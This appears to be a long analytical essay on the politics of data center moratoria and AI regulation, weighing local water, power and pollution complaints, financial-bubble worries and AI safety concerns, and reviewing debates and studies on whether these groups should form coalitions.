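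Some politicians want to go beyond local rules. In February 2026 Democratic legislators in New York proposed halting permits for new data centers for at least three years. Legislators in other states, including Georgia, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia, have also introduced bills for a pause. In Ohio, Trapnell reports, 71% of people polled by Bowling Green State University in October favored a temporary ban on new construction. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat there after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill would impose a national moratorium.

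### Whether the local complaints are true

The best-known error in the debate over AI's water use appeared in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. It said that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, would use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that critics exaggerate AI's environmental effects, showed that the comparison was wrong because of a mix-up between liters and cubic meters. Hao acknowledged the mistake.

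A short calculation could have caught the error. Google's plan allowed for 169 liters of water a second, or about 14.6 million liters a day. Divided among the town's 88,000 residents, that is 166 liters each, an ordinary amount for one person. If the data center used a thousand times as much as the residents, each of them would be using only a sixth of a liter a day. Masley estimated that the data center would use about a fifth as much water as the town.

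Masley is also right that data centers use little water nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly a tenth of one percent of what the country's public water systems supply. Generating their electricity used more than ten times as much, though most of that water did not come from drinking-water systems.

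His critics reply that national averages don't reflect the effect on a dry town. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies AI's water use, points out that cooling needs peak on the hottest days, when everyone else also needs water, so a local system may need expensive new capacity. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of new data centers since 2022 were in places with high water stress. The Oxford Internet Institute puts a medium-sized data center's use at 360,000 gallons a day, about as much as 1,200 American households, which would be a far larger share of the water used in a town of 5,000 people than in a large city.

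Even the corrected figure for Cerrillos is large for one customer, and a Chilean court partly reversed the project's permit because of concerns about water and climate change. Google then said it would start again with air cooling, which uses far less water but usually more electricity.

The evidence on electricity bills seems contradictory. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. But the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., attributed $9.3 billion in extra costs for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. These costs were payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks.

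Both findings can be true. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour must cover 10 cents of those costs. A data center then buys another 2 billion. If the utility has spare capacity, that share falls to 8.3 cents and everyone's bill goes down. If it has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new plants and lines, the share rises to 11.7 cents. Data centers therefore raise bills mainly where the grid is short of capacity and regulators let the utility spread the cost among all its customers. As demand grows, the favorable results from 2019 to 2024 become a less reliable guide.

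The complaint about pollution is strongest where companies generate their own power. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center found that Elon Musk's xAI had up to 35 gas turbines without air permits at its data center in Memphis, near mostly Black neighborhoods. Such turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The county later approved 15 of them. Tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but the law center objected that they left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. A data center that draws power from the grid pollutes less on site, apart from its backup generators, though power plants elsewhere may burn more fuel to supply it.

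The local case is therefore sound for some sites and weak for others. It supports strict conditions everywhere and bans in some places, but it does not by itself support a national moratorium, which would also stop data centers in places with plenty of water and clean power.

Correcting an exaggerated claim might not lose opponents much support. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's environmental harms, others a text about its environmental benefits, and a control group neither. On scales from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered the rating of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5. The positive text raised the rating by 21 points and reduced support for regulation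 by 4, a change that could easily be due to chance.

People's beliefs about the environment changed much more than their views on policy. The control group already leaned toward regulation, at 42, so most of that support probably has other causes. The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points, so a false claim about water could make people more distrustful of AI in general. However, the experiment measured only immediate reactions to a single text and did not ask about a moratorium.

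### Where the supporters part

Suppose a developer proposes a data center that recirculates its cooling water and generates its own electricity. Many neighbors would drop their objections if the power came from solar panels and batteries, though probably not if it came from gas turbines. Critics who warn of an AI bubble would be no happier, because a private power plant means more debt. Safety advocates might be more worried, since a company that doesn't have to wait for a grid connection can start training its next model sooner.

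Now suppose the company builds in another country instead. The American neighbors get everything they wanted. Bubble critics will ask who lent the money, because an American pension fund can lose as much on a failed project in Abu Dhabi as on one in Ohio. Safety advocates gain almost nothing, and may lose something if the new site is harder for American regulators to inspect. They would need export controls on chips or an international agreement. A local ban has the same limitation, since a developer that Piqua turns away can look for land in the next county.

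A financial crash that halted construction would divide them again. Neighbors would get their quiet, but might have to help pay for power lines built for customers who never arrived. Bubble critics would no longer need a moratorium and would turn to protecting workers and retirees. Some might even have opposed a sudden moratorium before the crash, for fear of setting it off. Safety advocates would still want limits, because the existing chips would keep working and surviving companies could buy them cheaply from bankrupt ones.

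### When the reasons matter

When a town votes yes or no on a single project, voters can keep their reasons private. Those reasons start to matter when somebody has to design, adjust, trade away or end a policy, because groups with different reasons then want different things.

| Decision | Neighbors | Bubble critics | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: what should the rule limit? | Water, noise, emissions and costs to other customers | Debt, tax breaks and unsecured promises | Computing power for training the most advanced models |
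| Adjust: which projects should be exempt? | Clean ones that pay their own way | Ones whose investors can absorb the losses | Ones that cannot train such models |
| Trade: what would they accept instead? | Enforceable local standards and lower bills | Financial guarantees and limits on risky lending | Licensing and independent control of training |
| End: when should it stop? | When the local standards are in force | When companies can pay their debts, or after a crash | When developers can show that their models are controllable |

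A supporter can test a proposal by setting aside each reason in turn and asking whether the others still justify the same rule, with the same exemptions and end date. Neighbors' complaints about a site justify Grove City's thresholds even if AI is neither a bubble nor a danger to humanity. If those complaints were false, the safety advocates' reason would still support some limit on computing power, but not a limit of 500,000 gallons of water a day.

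Such an alliance is most vulnerable when it is offered a trade. If Congress offered strict rules on water and electricity bills in return for letting construction resume, neighbors could accept in good conscience, and safety advocates would lose most of their allies at once. A fixed term, such as the six months in Maine or the three years proposed in New York, postpones the argument about when to end a moratorium until the term runs out and legislators have to decide whether to renew it.

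## The arguments for and against a united front

In a united front, groups deliberately press for a shared demand while keeping their different aims and reasons. They have to decide how closely to work together, whereas neighbors, bubble critics and safety advocates can vote for the same moratorium without meeting. People who disagree about whether AI's critics should join forces often have different arrangements in mind, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

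### Four degrees of cooperation

| Degree | What the partners take on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Putting their names to one text | The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 |
| Alliance on one bill | Lobbying for or against it until the vote | The left-right alliance against federal preemption of state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 |
| Separate campaigns that coordinate | Shared events or timing, while each keeps its own name and demands | The march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug held in London in February 2026 |
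| Single movement | One identity and one program | The popular AI safety movement that some advocates want to build |

PauseAI campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Pull the Plug, whose founders include Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that about 300 people attended the two groups' joint march at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. PauseAI's British branch kept its own sign-up page and demands.

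### Numbers against money

AI companies and their investors can outspend their critics. By April 2026, Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, claimed to have raised $140 million. Transformer reports that another group planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms. Safety advocates cannot draw large enough crowds of their own to offset this spending. A March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew a couple of hundred people at most.

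Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer for *The AI safety movement needs normies* that AI safety will never match the industry's power unless it is "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He also expects Congress to legislate on AI, and the organized constituencies that take part to shape the law. If safety advocates stay away, he thinks the law will leave out their concerns.

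McCoy's argument most directly supports an alliance on a single bill. A senator has little to fear from a joint statement, but more to fear from a union that can tell its members how the senator voted. A union can do this without merging with any other group.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, also thinks that organized constituencies shape laws, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In *Press Play To Continue*, a response to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill for a moratorium on data centers, he points out that labor and environmental groups have bigger lobbies and memberships than people worried about catastrophe, so those groups would settle the details. Safety advocates might get a halt to construction but no limits on the AI that companies develop for internal use. He thinks a pause in the United States alone would be worse than none, because chips, money and researchers would move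 elsewhere, perhaps outside democratic control. An international treaty might prevent that, but it would take years to negotiate, and politicians want something to show voters before the next election.

Leicht accepts in *Seductive Salience* that broad alliances are good at stopping bills. The opponents of preemption ranged from artists in Nashville to listeners of Steve Bannon's show. They only had to agree that they disliked it, but to write a law they would have to agree on what they want.

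California's SB 53 is a partial counterexample. Unions and AI safety groups both supported it, but Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, so they did not have to negotiate a text among themselves. An alliance can therefore help pass a precise law if somebody else drafts it, though SB 53 required far less of companies than a pause would.

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows where McCoy and Leicht disagree. Suppose safety advocates badly want one clause in a law, such as a strict ban on exporting chips. If they campaign alone, they have a 5% chance of getting a law passed, and a law that passes has a 90% chance of containing the clause. If they join an alliance, the chance of passing a law rises to 40%, but the chance that it contains the clause falls to 10%.

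| | Alone | In an alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law with the clause | 4.5% | 4% |
| Chance of a law without it | 0.5% | 36% |
| Expected value if a law without the clause is worth −0.5 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| Expected value if a law without the clause is worth 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The chance of getting a law with the clause is about the same either way, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether a law without it is better than no law. Leicht thinks it would be worse. *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply from someone who expects the AI race to end in extinction, says that some safety advocates would happily take the slowdown from a data center moratorium even without the other measures. It also predicts that the president would veto a US-only pause or negotiate an international one instead. Leicht answers that this assumes a lot, because the president and security officials would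 need to be strong enough to delay a popular bill for years, yet unwilling or unable to kill it.

### Whether everyday worries lead to larger ones

John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, mainly fears extinction, but he thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates this with a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office and a data center behind the local school. Nobody knows what his teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and his older child wants to leave college to work in construction. Sherman would start with those worries. He hopes that people who object to companies reshaping their lives without consent will also object to companies building systems they cannot control.

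His plan calls for something close to a single movement, and it fails if people stop at their first worry, as a homeowner might after blocking a data center. Some safety advocates also think their main difficulty is getting people to understand what companies are trying to build. Listeners picture a better chatbot, not a system that could outmaneuver every human, and talk of present harms makes that misunderstanding harder to correct. The policies these advocates consider adequate, such as strict limits on how many advanced chips a private person may own, would look absurd to voters who don't understand the danger.

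Transformer's best answer is that safety advocates have little public attention to lose. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

Some effective altruists argue that discrimination now and extinction later both come from the power of a few companies to take risks with other people's lives. If language models are stochastic parrots, companies can use talk of superintelligence to excuse the harm their flawed products do. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's survival. In both cases, they argue, the public should slow the companies' research, counter the hype and take control of the decisions. Coalitions with mixed motives have restrained technologies before, for example by holding back genetically modified crops in some regions.

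Groups that share an opponent may still want different remedies, however. Breaking a dominant AI company into five would please people whose main complaint is concentrated power, but it would alarm safety advocates who think competition makes companies race. For this reason, *contra leicht on ai pauses* doubts that having several leading companies is good. A shared opponent is therefore a better argument for coordinating separate campaigns than for forming a single movement, which would have to choose one remedy.

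### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) gives four reasons not to create a popular movement for AI safety. He accepts some cooperation and would like to see narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. In practice, this would look much like separate campaigns that coordinate.

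One of his reasons is that useful policy demands keep changing with the technology. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level would by now be asking for something unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated demand, but supporters who marched for it may feel betrayed. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, whereas nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

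A reader objected that populist movements change their demands all the time. The Brexit coalition reassembled within a decade under the same leader, who now said that elites had thwarted Brexit. This is a good answer to the claim that a movement would fall apart, but it does not show that its new demands would be wiser. The reader agreed that such demands usually make bad policy.

Leicht also predicts movement capture, in which other aims displace those of a movement's founders. Safety advocates would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, corporations or the environment, and those causes are easier to explain and more popular than AI safety.

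Two people who wrote about the London march had opposite complaints. *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026) is by a marcher who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone but otherwise welcomes AI. The marcher found the mood "generic lefty anti-big-tech" and noticed that one speaker objected to powering data centers with nuclear reactors. In the discussions afterward, one table reported that its members could all agree on letting people hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The skeptic sayyesdono, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, heard speakers hype AI as transformative and called that approach "the worst possible popular front".

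Each marcher thought the other side had set the tone, so neither account is good evidence of capture. But even separate campaigns can lose supporters by holding joint events. The first marcher might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organized with a group the marcher dislikes.

*contra leicht on ai pauses* replies that an anti-AI movement is forming whether or not Leicht approves, so safety advocates should help steer it. Leicht agrees that a movement is coming and has conceded that people concerned about AI should be free to take part. But he doubts that safety advocates can steer it precisely enough, and fears that they will discredit their cause by joining. The November votes on data centers fit both accounts, since the opposition was large but mostly about local concerns.

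His argument about manufactured support is that politicians treat 5,000 angry callers as a sign that many other voters feel the same way, but stop drawing that inference if they learn that a donor paid to organize the callers. They may then start to doubt genuine callers too. Opponents already make this accusation. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, calls McCoy's group, Humans First, a fake grassroots movement, though it does not establish that the charge is true.

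In a comment on Leicht's essay, Sherman wrote "How dare you?" and said that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who hears about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht answered that he opposes creating public engagement strategically, not engagement itself, and that if the public cares as much as Sherman says, nobody needs to build a movement.

A stronger reply is that genuine movements often have a few organizers behind them. Joseph Miller, the head of PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the British abolitionists. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts how a small number of people founded a committee against the slave trade in 1787 and combined lobbying with a growing popular campaign. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, but two decades may be too long for those who expect superintelligence within a few years. An alliance of existing organizations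 is also less exposed to the charge than a new group, because AI safety donors clearly didn't create organizations like the AFL-CIO.

Finally, Leicht worries about the credibility of experts. Most people know little about AI safety, so a badly behaved protester could define the whole field for them. Militant activists can help moderates by making them look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Insulate Britain, for example, annoyed the public by blocking major roads, but the research group Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht thinks this works only when the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult if they share donors. He later added that no sympathetic moderates stood to benefit from the data center bill, because Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman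 rejected its premise within hours.

Sherman has already caused the kind of trouble Leicht has in mind. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the race down. The Center's quick response shows that an organization can separate itself from a colleague's rhetoric, but the public may not notice when it does.

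On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and people on different sides also drew lessons from the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set a July date for the accused man's preliminary hearing. He had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Brian Merchant thought the story went beyond AI safety because it was about billionaires whom democracy barely holds to account.

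Transformer concluded that safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. It pointed out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if dire warnings reliably radicalized people. This is some evidence against the idea that a larger movement must be more violent. But a single attack cannot show that better organizing would have prevented it. The reported link to PauseAI's chat is also the kind of association that Leicht fears.

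### The climate movement as a model and a warning

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks AI's critics could learn from the climate movement's variety. Some climate groups try to change public opinion, while others buy shares in energy companies or campaign for candidates. She says this variety works because the groups agree on an overall goal, to slow and reverse global heating. They have also made a distant danger tangible by connecting it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. AI's critics have no comparable goal, and Rogers is unsure whether they could agree on one, although she suggests regular meetings might help.

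*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that safety advocates lose credibility when they comment on housing, feminism or the Middle East, and treats the climate movement as a warning. It compares them to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay calls this kind of commentary "hobby politics" and distinguishes it from the politics that safety advocates cannot avoid, such as regulating chips and negotiating treaties.

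The essay gives several reasons why climate change became a partisan issue in the United States. Carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened companies, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting the issue as a left-wing obsession. The proposed remedies also resembled things the left already wanted. Activists then took positions on many other causes, which confirmed skeptical Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a broader left-wing agenda. The essay recommends that AI safety organizations stay nonpartisan, that their public figures keep their views on other causes to themselves, and that advocates cultivate champions in both parties, so that AI safety doesn't become partisan in the same way.

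This is a good argument against a single movement with a broad progressive program, but not against a joint statement or a bipartisan bill, which is what the essay recommends. It also applies less to complaints about lost jobs and data centers than to housing policy, because those complaints are about AI. And if companies did much to make climate change partisan, more disciplined activists might not have prevented it. AI companies have the same incentive, and if their closest political allies are on the right, much of the opposition will gather on the left whatever safety advocates say.

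A commenter on the essay thinks that avoiding the left was the mistake. The commenter argues that safety-minded people who had absorbed the left's distrust of the profit motive would have been less willing to work at AI companies. The essay's author replied that much of the left rejects the basic premise of AI safety because it thinks AI is a scam. The author also named Republicans who worry about AI, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and stressed that their party held power. Democrats will control the Senate from January, but a bill still needs President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

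AI may not become as polarized an issue as climate change. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in which political messages about AI's economic effects reduced polarization but also made people less willing to act.

### Words that partners understand differently

The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). It means a group held together by a word that its members understand differently. Critch had asked about thirty people what they meant by "consciousness" and remembered seventeen different answers, such as introspection, being awake, and feeling pleasure and pain. Most people were surprised by the others' answers, yet nearly everyone agreed that consciousness was valuable. The interviews were informal and he reported them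 from memory, so they only illustrate the idea.

Confusion about what a word means helps a conflationary alliance gain members. If one person means A by the word and another means B, both will sign a statement that praises it, but a precise definition would drive one of them away. Members therefore have a reason, which they may not notice, to leave the word vague. They may want different things, unlike Mongin's villagers, whose unanimity was spurious because they wanted the same bridge for opposite reasons.

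Supporters of a data center moratorium already use the same words to mean different things. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, Sanders spoke at length about the risk of extinction. Transformer noted that Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The bill would lift the ban once legislation ensures that AI is "safe and effective", but it defines neither word. A parent considers a chatbot safe if it does not harm a child, while a safety researcher also wants to know whether the system could escape human control.

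"AI is dangerous" may be the least stable slogan for a united front. Leicht observes that many of the people most inclined to worry about AI are also the most receptive to the idea that it is a scam. They can use the same slogan as people who fear superintelligence, but they will want different protections.

Joint statements are the most likely to hide this kind of disagreement, because nobody has to apply the words to a real case. Allies working on a bill discover it sooner, when someone drafts the definitions. The risk is what *beware the moral homophone* calls a "coalitional divorce", in which people who acted alike find out too late that they never shared a principle.

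In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch says he tries not to build such alliances unless he is willing to say openly that people mean different things by the word and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously. A statement could do this by listing the dangers its signers have in mind. Some people might then refuse to sign, but the rest would know what they had agreed to.

### Refusals from the left

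Some left-leaning critics reject closer cooperation because they object to how AI safety advocates think. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, which in their account multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people. No present injustice can outweigh the result, they argue, so "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such methods dominate.

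This is a strong objection to a single movement whose leaders set priorities in that way. But a person can fear extinction without counting future generations. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within their lifetimes already means 80 million expected deaths. Müller and Spielkamp would still object, fairly, that the 1% is an opinion and not a measurement, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the chance as zero.

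They also argue that longtermism suits the industry because companies keep their profits unless AI escapes control, in which case profits would no longer matter. Companies can also fund safety research and look responsible without answering for the harm they do now. The argument applies better to research grants than to PauseAI, whose main demand would cost AI companies a lot of money.

Others have voiced the same suspicion as AlgorithmWatch. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused traditional AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Some people in the field share his unease. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher, once said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

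Evidence that safety advocates are sincere does not necessarily help build a united front. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI truly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added. Duncan still distrusts the community because of what he describes as its history of abusive experiments, race science and affection for autocracy. Someone who accepts all his criticisms could still support the same audit bill as a safety group, but would be unlikely to join a movement the group leads.

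One reader of Transformer wants the populist left and AI safety advocates to work together, and thinks the safety advocates should support environmental demands they consider unimportant in exchange for allies who trust them. The reader thinks company money in elections is destroying that trust, and knows progressives who liked Alex Bores while OpenAI was spending against him but felt neutral once Anthropic started funding him.

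## What experiments and campaigns show about broad coalitions

Some critics on the left refuse to campaign with AI safety advocates because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. If they are right, an alliance would do their cause some harm even if their partners were sincere. Researchers have tested this claim, and others have measured which warnings about AI make people willing to act. Several mixed coalitions have also campaigned since 2025, so we can compare what they did with what McCoy and Leicht expected of them.

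### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed participants news headlines and then asked them what AI might do. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

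One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

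The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
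| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would probably have met that threshold by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upward.

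Six of the seven changes go against the distraction hypothesis, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception is the second experiment's result for impact, where people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms almost half a point less serious. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's figures suggest that the true change was probably between a drop of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but the results are less definite than the article's title.

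The experiments also cover only one kind of distraction. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics of 2023 worried about where money, talent and political influence would go. A foundation could move its grants from work on discrimination to work on extinction risk even if the public stayed just as worried about discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, notes that the Zurich results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

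Based on the experiments, union members who hear about the risk of extinction from AI will probably still care about their jobs. This is somewhat reassuring for a union leader deciding whether to share a platform with someone who fears superintelligence. It is less reassuring for a small research group that competes with AI safety organizations for grants.

### Which harms move people to act

A March 2026 randomized trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 British adults. It scored each argument by how willing people were to act after reading it. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These are index scores, not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

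Arguments about job losses did much worse than ordinary polls would suggest. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), in which the Lab describes its results, says that people mention jobs most often when nobody prompts them. Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. But the Lab could assign people only arguments to read, not feelings, so anger may be a sign that someone was already inclined to act.

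The order of the middle arguments is uncertain. If the Lab divided its participants evenly, about 315 people read each argument. If a quarter of them signed the petition, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for one argument and about 7 for a comparison between two. The gap between environmental harm and extinction is probably too wide to be due to chance, but chance may explain smaller gaps.

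It is unclear who paid for the trial. The Lab had sought $52,750 for this kind of research through Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, but the proposal had raised nothing by early December 2025. The Lab's general funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups that organize around data centers and AI. The article in Waging Nonviolence urges other foundations to do the same. One of the Lab's funders therefore had good reason to welcome the finding, but that doesn't show the result is wrong, and the Lab registered its plan in advance.

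An American study produced a different winner but the same loser. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 people compared 18 messages on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

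A simple way to score such answers is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

With these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as most compelling 1,000 times and least compelling 700 times would score about 0.09, and a message with equal numbers of each would score zero. Jobs scored highest and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk scored lowest.

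Because respondents had to choose between messages, the study gives a clear ranking but doesn't show how persuasive the messages are in absolute terms. Someone who found all 18 alarming would still have to call some of them the least compelling. The study also didn't measure behavior. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could substantially lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" did very badly. Without it, the theme's average was zero.

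Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but their results are less uniform. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second-worst in some other groups. Weapons of mass destruction scored respectably, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That score matters to safety advocates because AI helping someone build such a weapon is one of the catastrophes they fear. People may have resisted the abstractness of "existential risk" more than the scale of the disaster.

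Two of the four authors worked for the Seismic Foundation, which later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The other two came from the campaign agency Blue State and the European think tank CFG. All three organizations have a professional interest in public campaigns. But people who want the public to worry about advanced AI would presumably have preferred to find that the direct warning works, which makes their result on extinction more credible.

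The two studies seem to contradict each other about jobs. The American one did not test environmental harm, so it did not compare jobs with the argument that was most effective in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest another explanation. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely thought of it as a political matter, because they saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. A person can therefore find a message about jobs very compelling without acting on it politically, whereas someone concerned about a planned data center can attend a council meeting.

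John Sherman's plan depends on people moving from an everyday worry to a larger one, and neither study tested whether they do. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that mobilizing people over jobs and children will create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI risk, but they measured only which messages people preferred. Someone willing to act against a data center may not support licensing the training of advanced models. A proper test would recruit people into a campaign about one harm and, months later, compare their support for a policy aimed at another harm with that of people who were never recruited. Until someone runs such a test, the experiments can only help campaigners choose their opening messages.

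### Large majorities with other priorities

Polls on AI regulation look far more encouraging for a united front than the message tests do. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely American voters on February 19 and 20. Given two visions of AI's future, 80% chose human control, strong oversight and accountable companies, while 10% chose fast development with few heavy rules. Most Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) chose the first vision. On a separate question, 69% agreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, while 9% disagreed.

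The wording helped produce these margins. The first vision combined human control with protection for children, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and legal accountability. A voter who cared about only one of these had a reason to choose that vision, so nobody can tell which one attracted the most support. The second vision did not mention the possible benefits of fast progress, such as new medicines. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements that pollsters read to them, which probably raised the figure for superintelligence. Because the pollsters had to weight the answers heavily, the margin of error is 4.7 points, about what a simple random sample of 435 people would give. But none of these flaws could turn 80 to 10 into a close result.

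A 2025 Gallup poll that did mention a tradeoff had a similar result, with 80% of Americans wanting rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

These polls don't measure how much people care. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions decide it with little regard for majority opinion. This would explain why lopsided polls led to so few federal rules. It also supports McCoy's argument for working with organized groups, since a union or a church can get a politician's attention for an issue its members would not have raised themselves.

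### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The largest victory for a mixed coalition so far was against a proposed moratorium on AI regulation, not one on data centers. In 2025 House Republicans advanced a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI regulations enacted by 43 states since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). In California alone the ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals.

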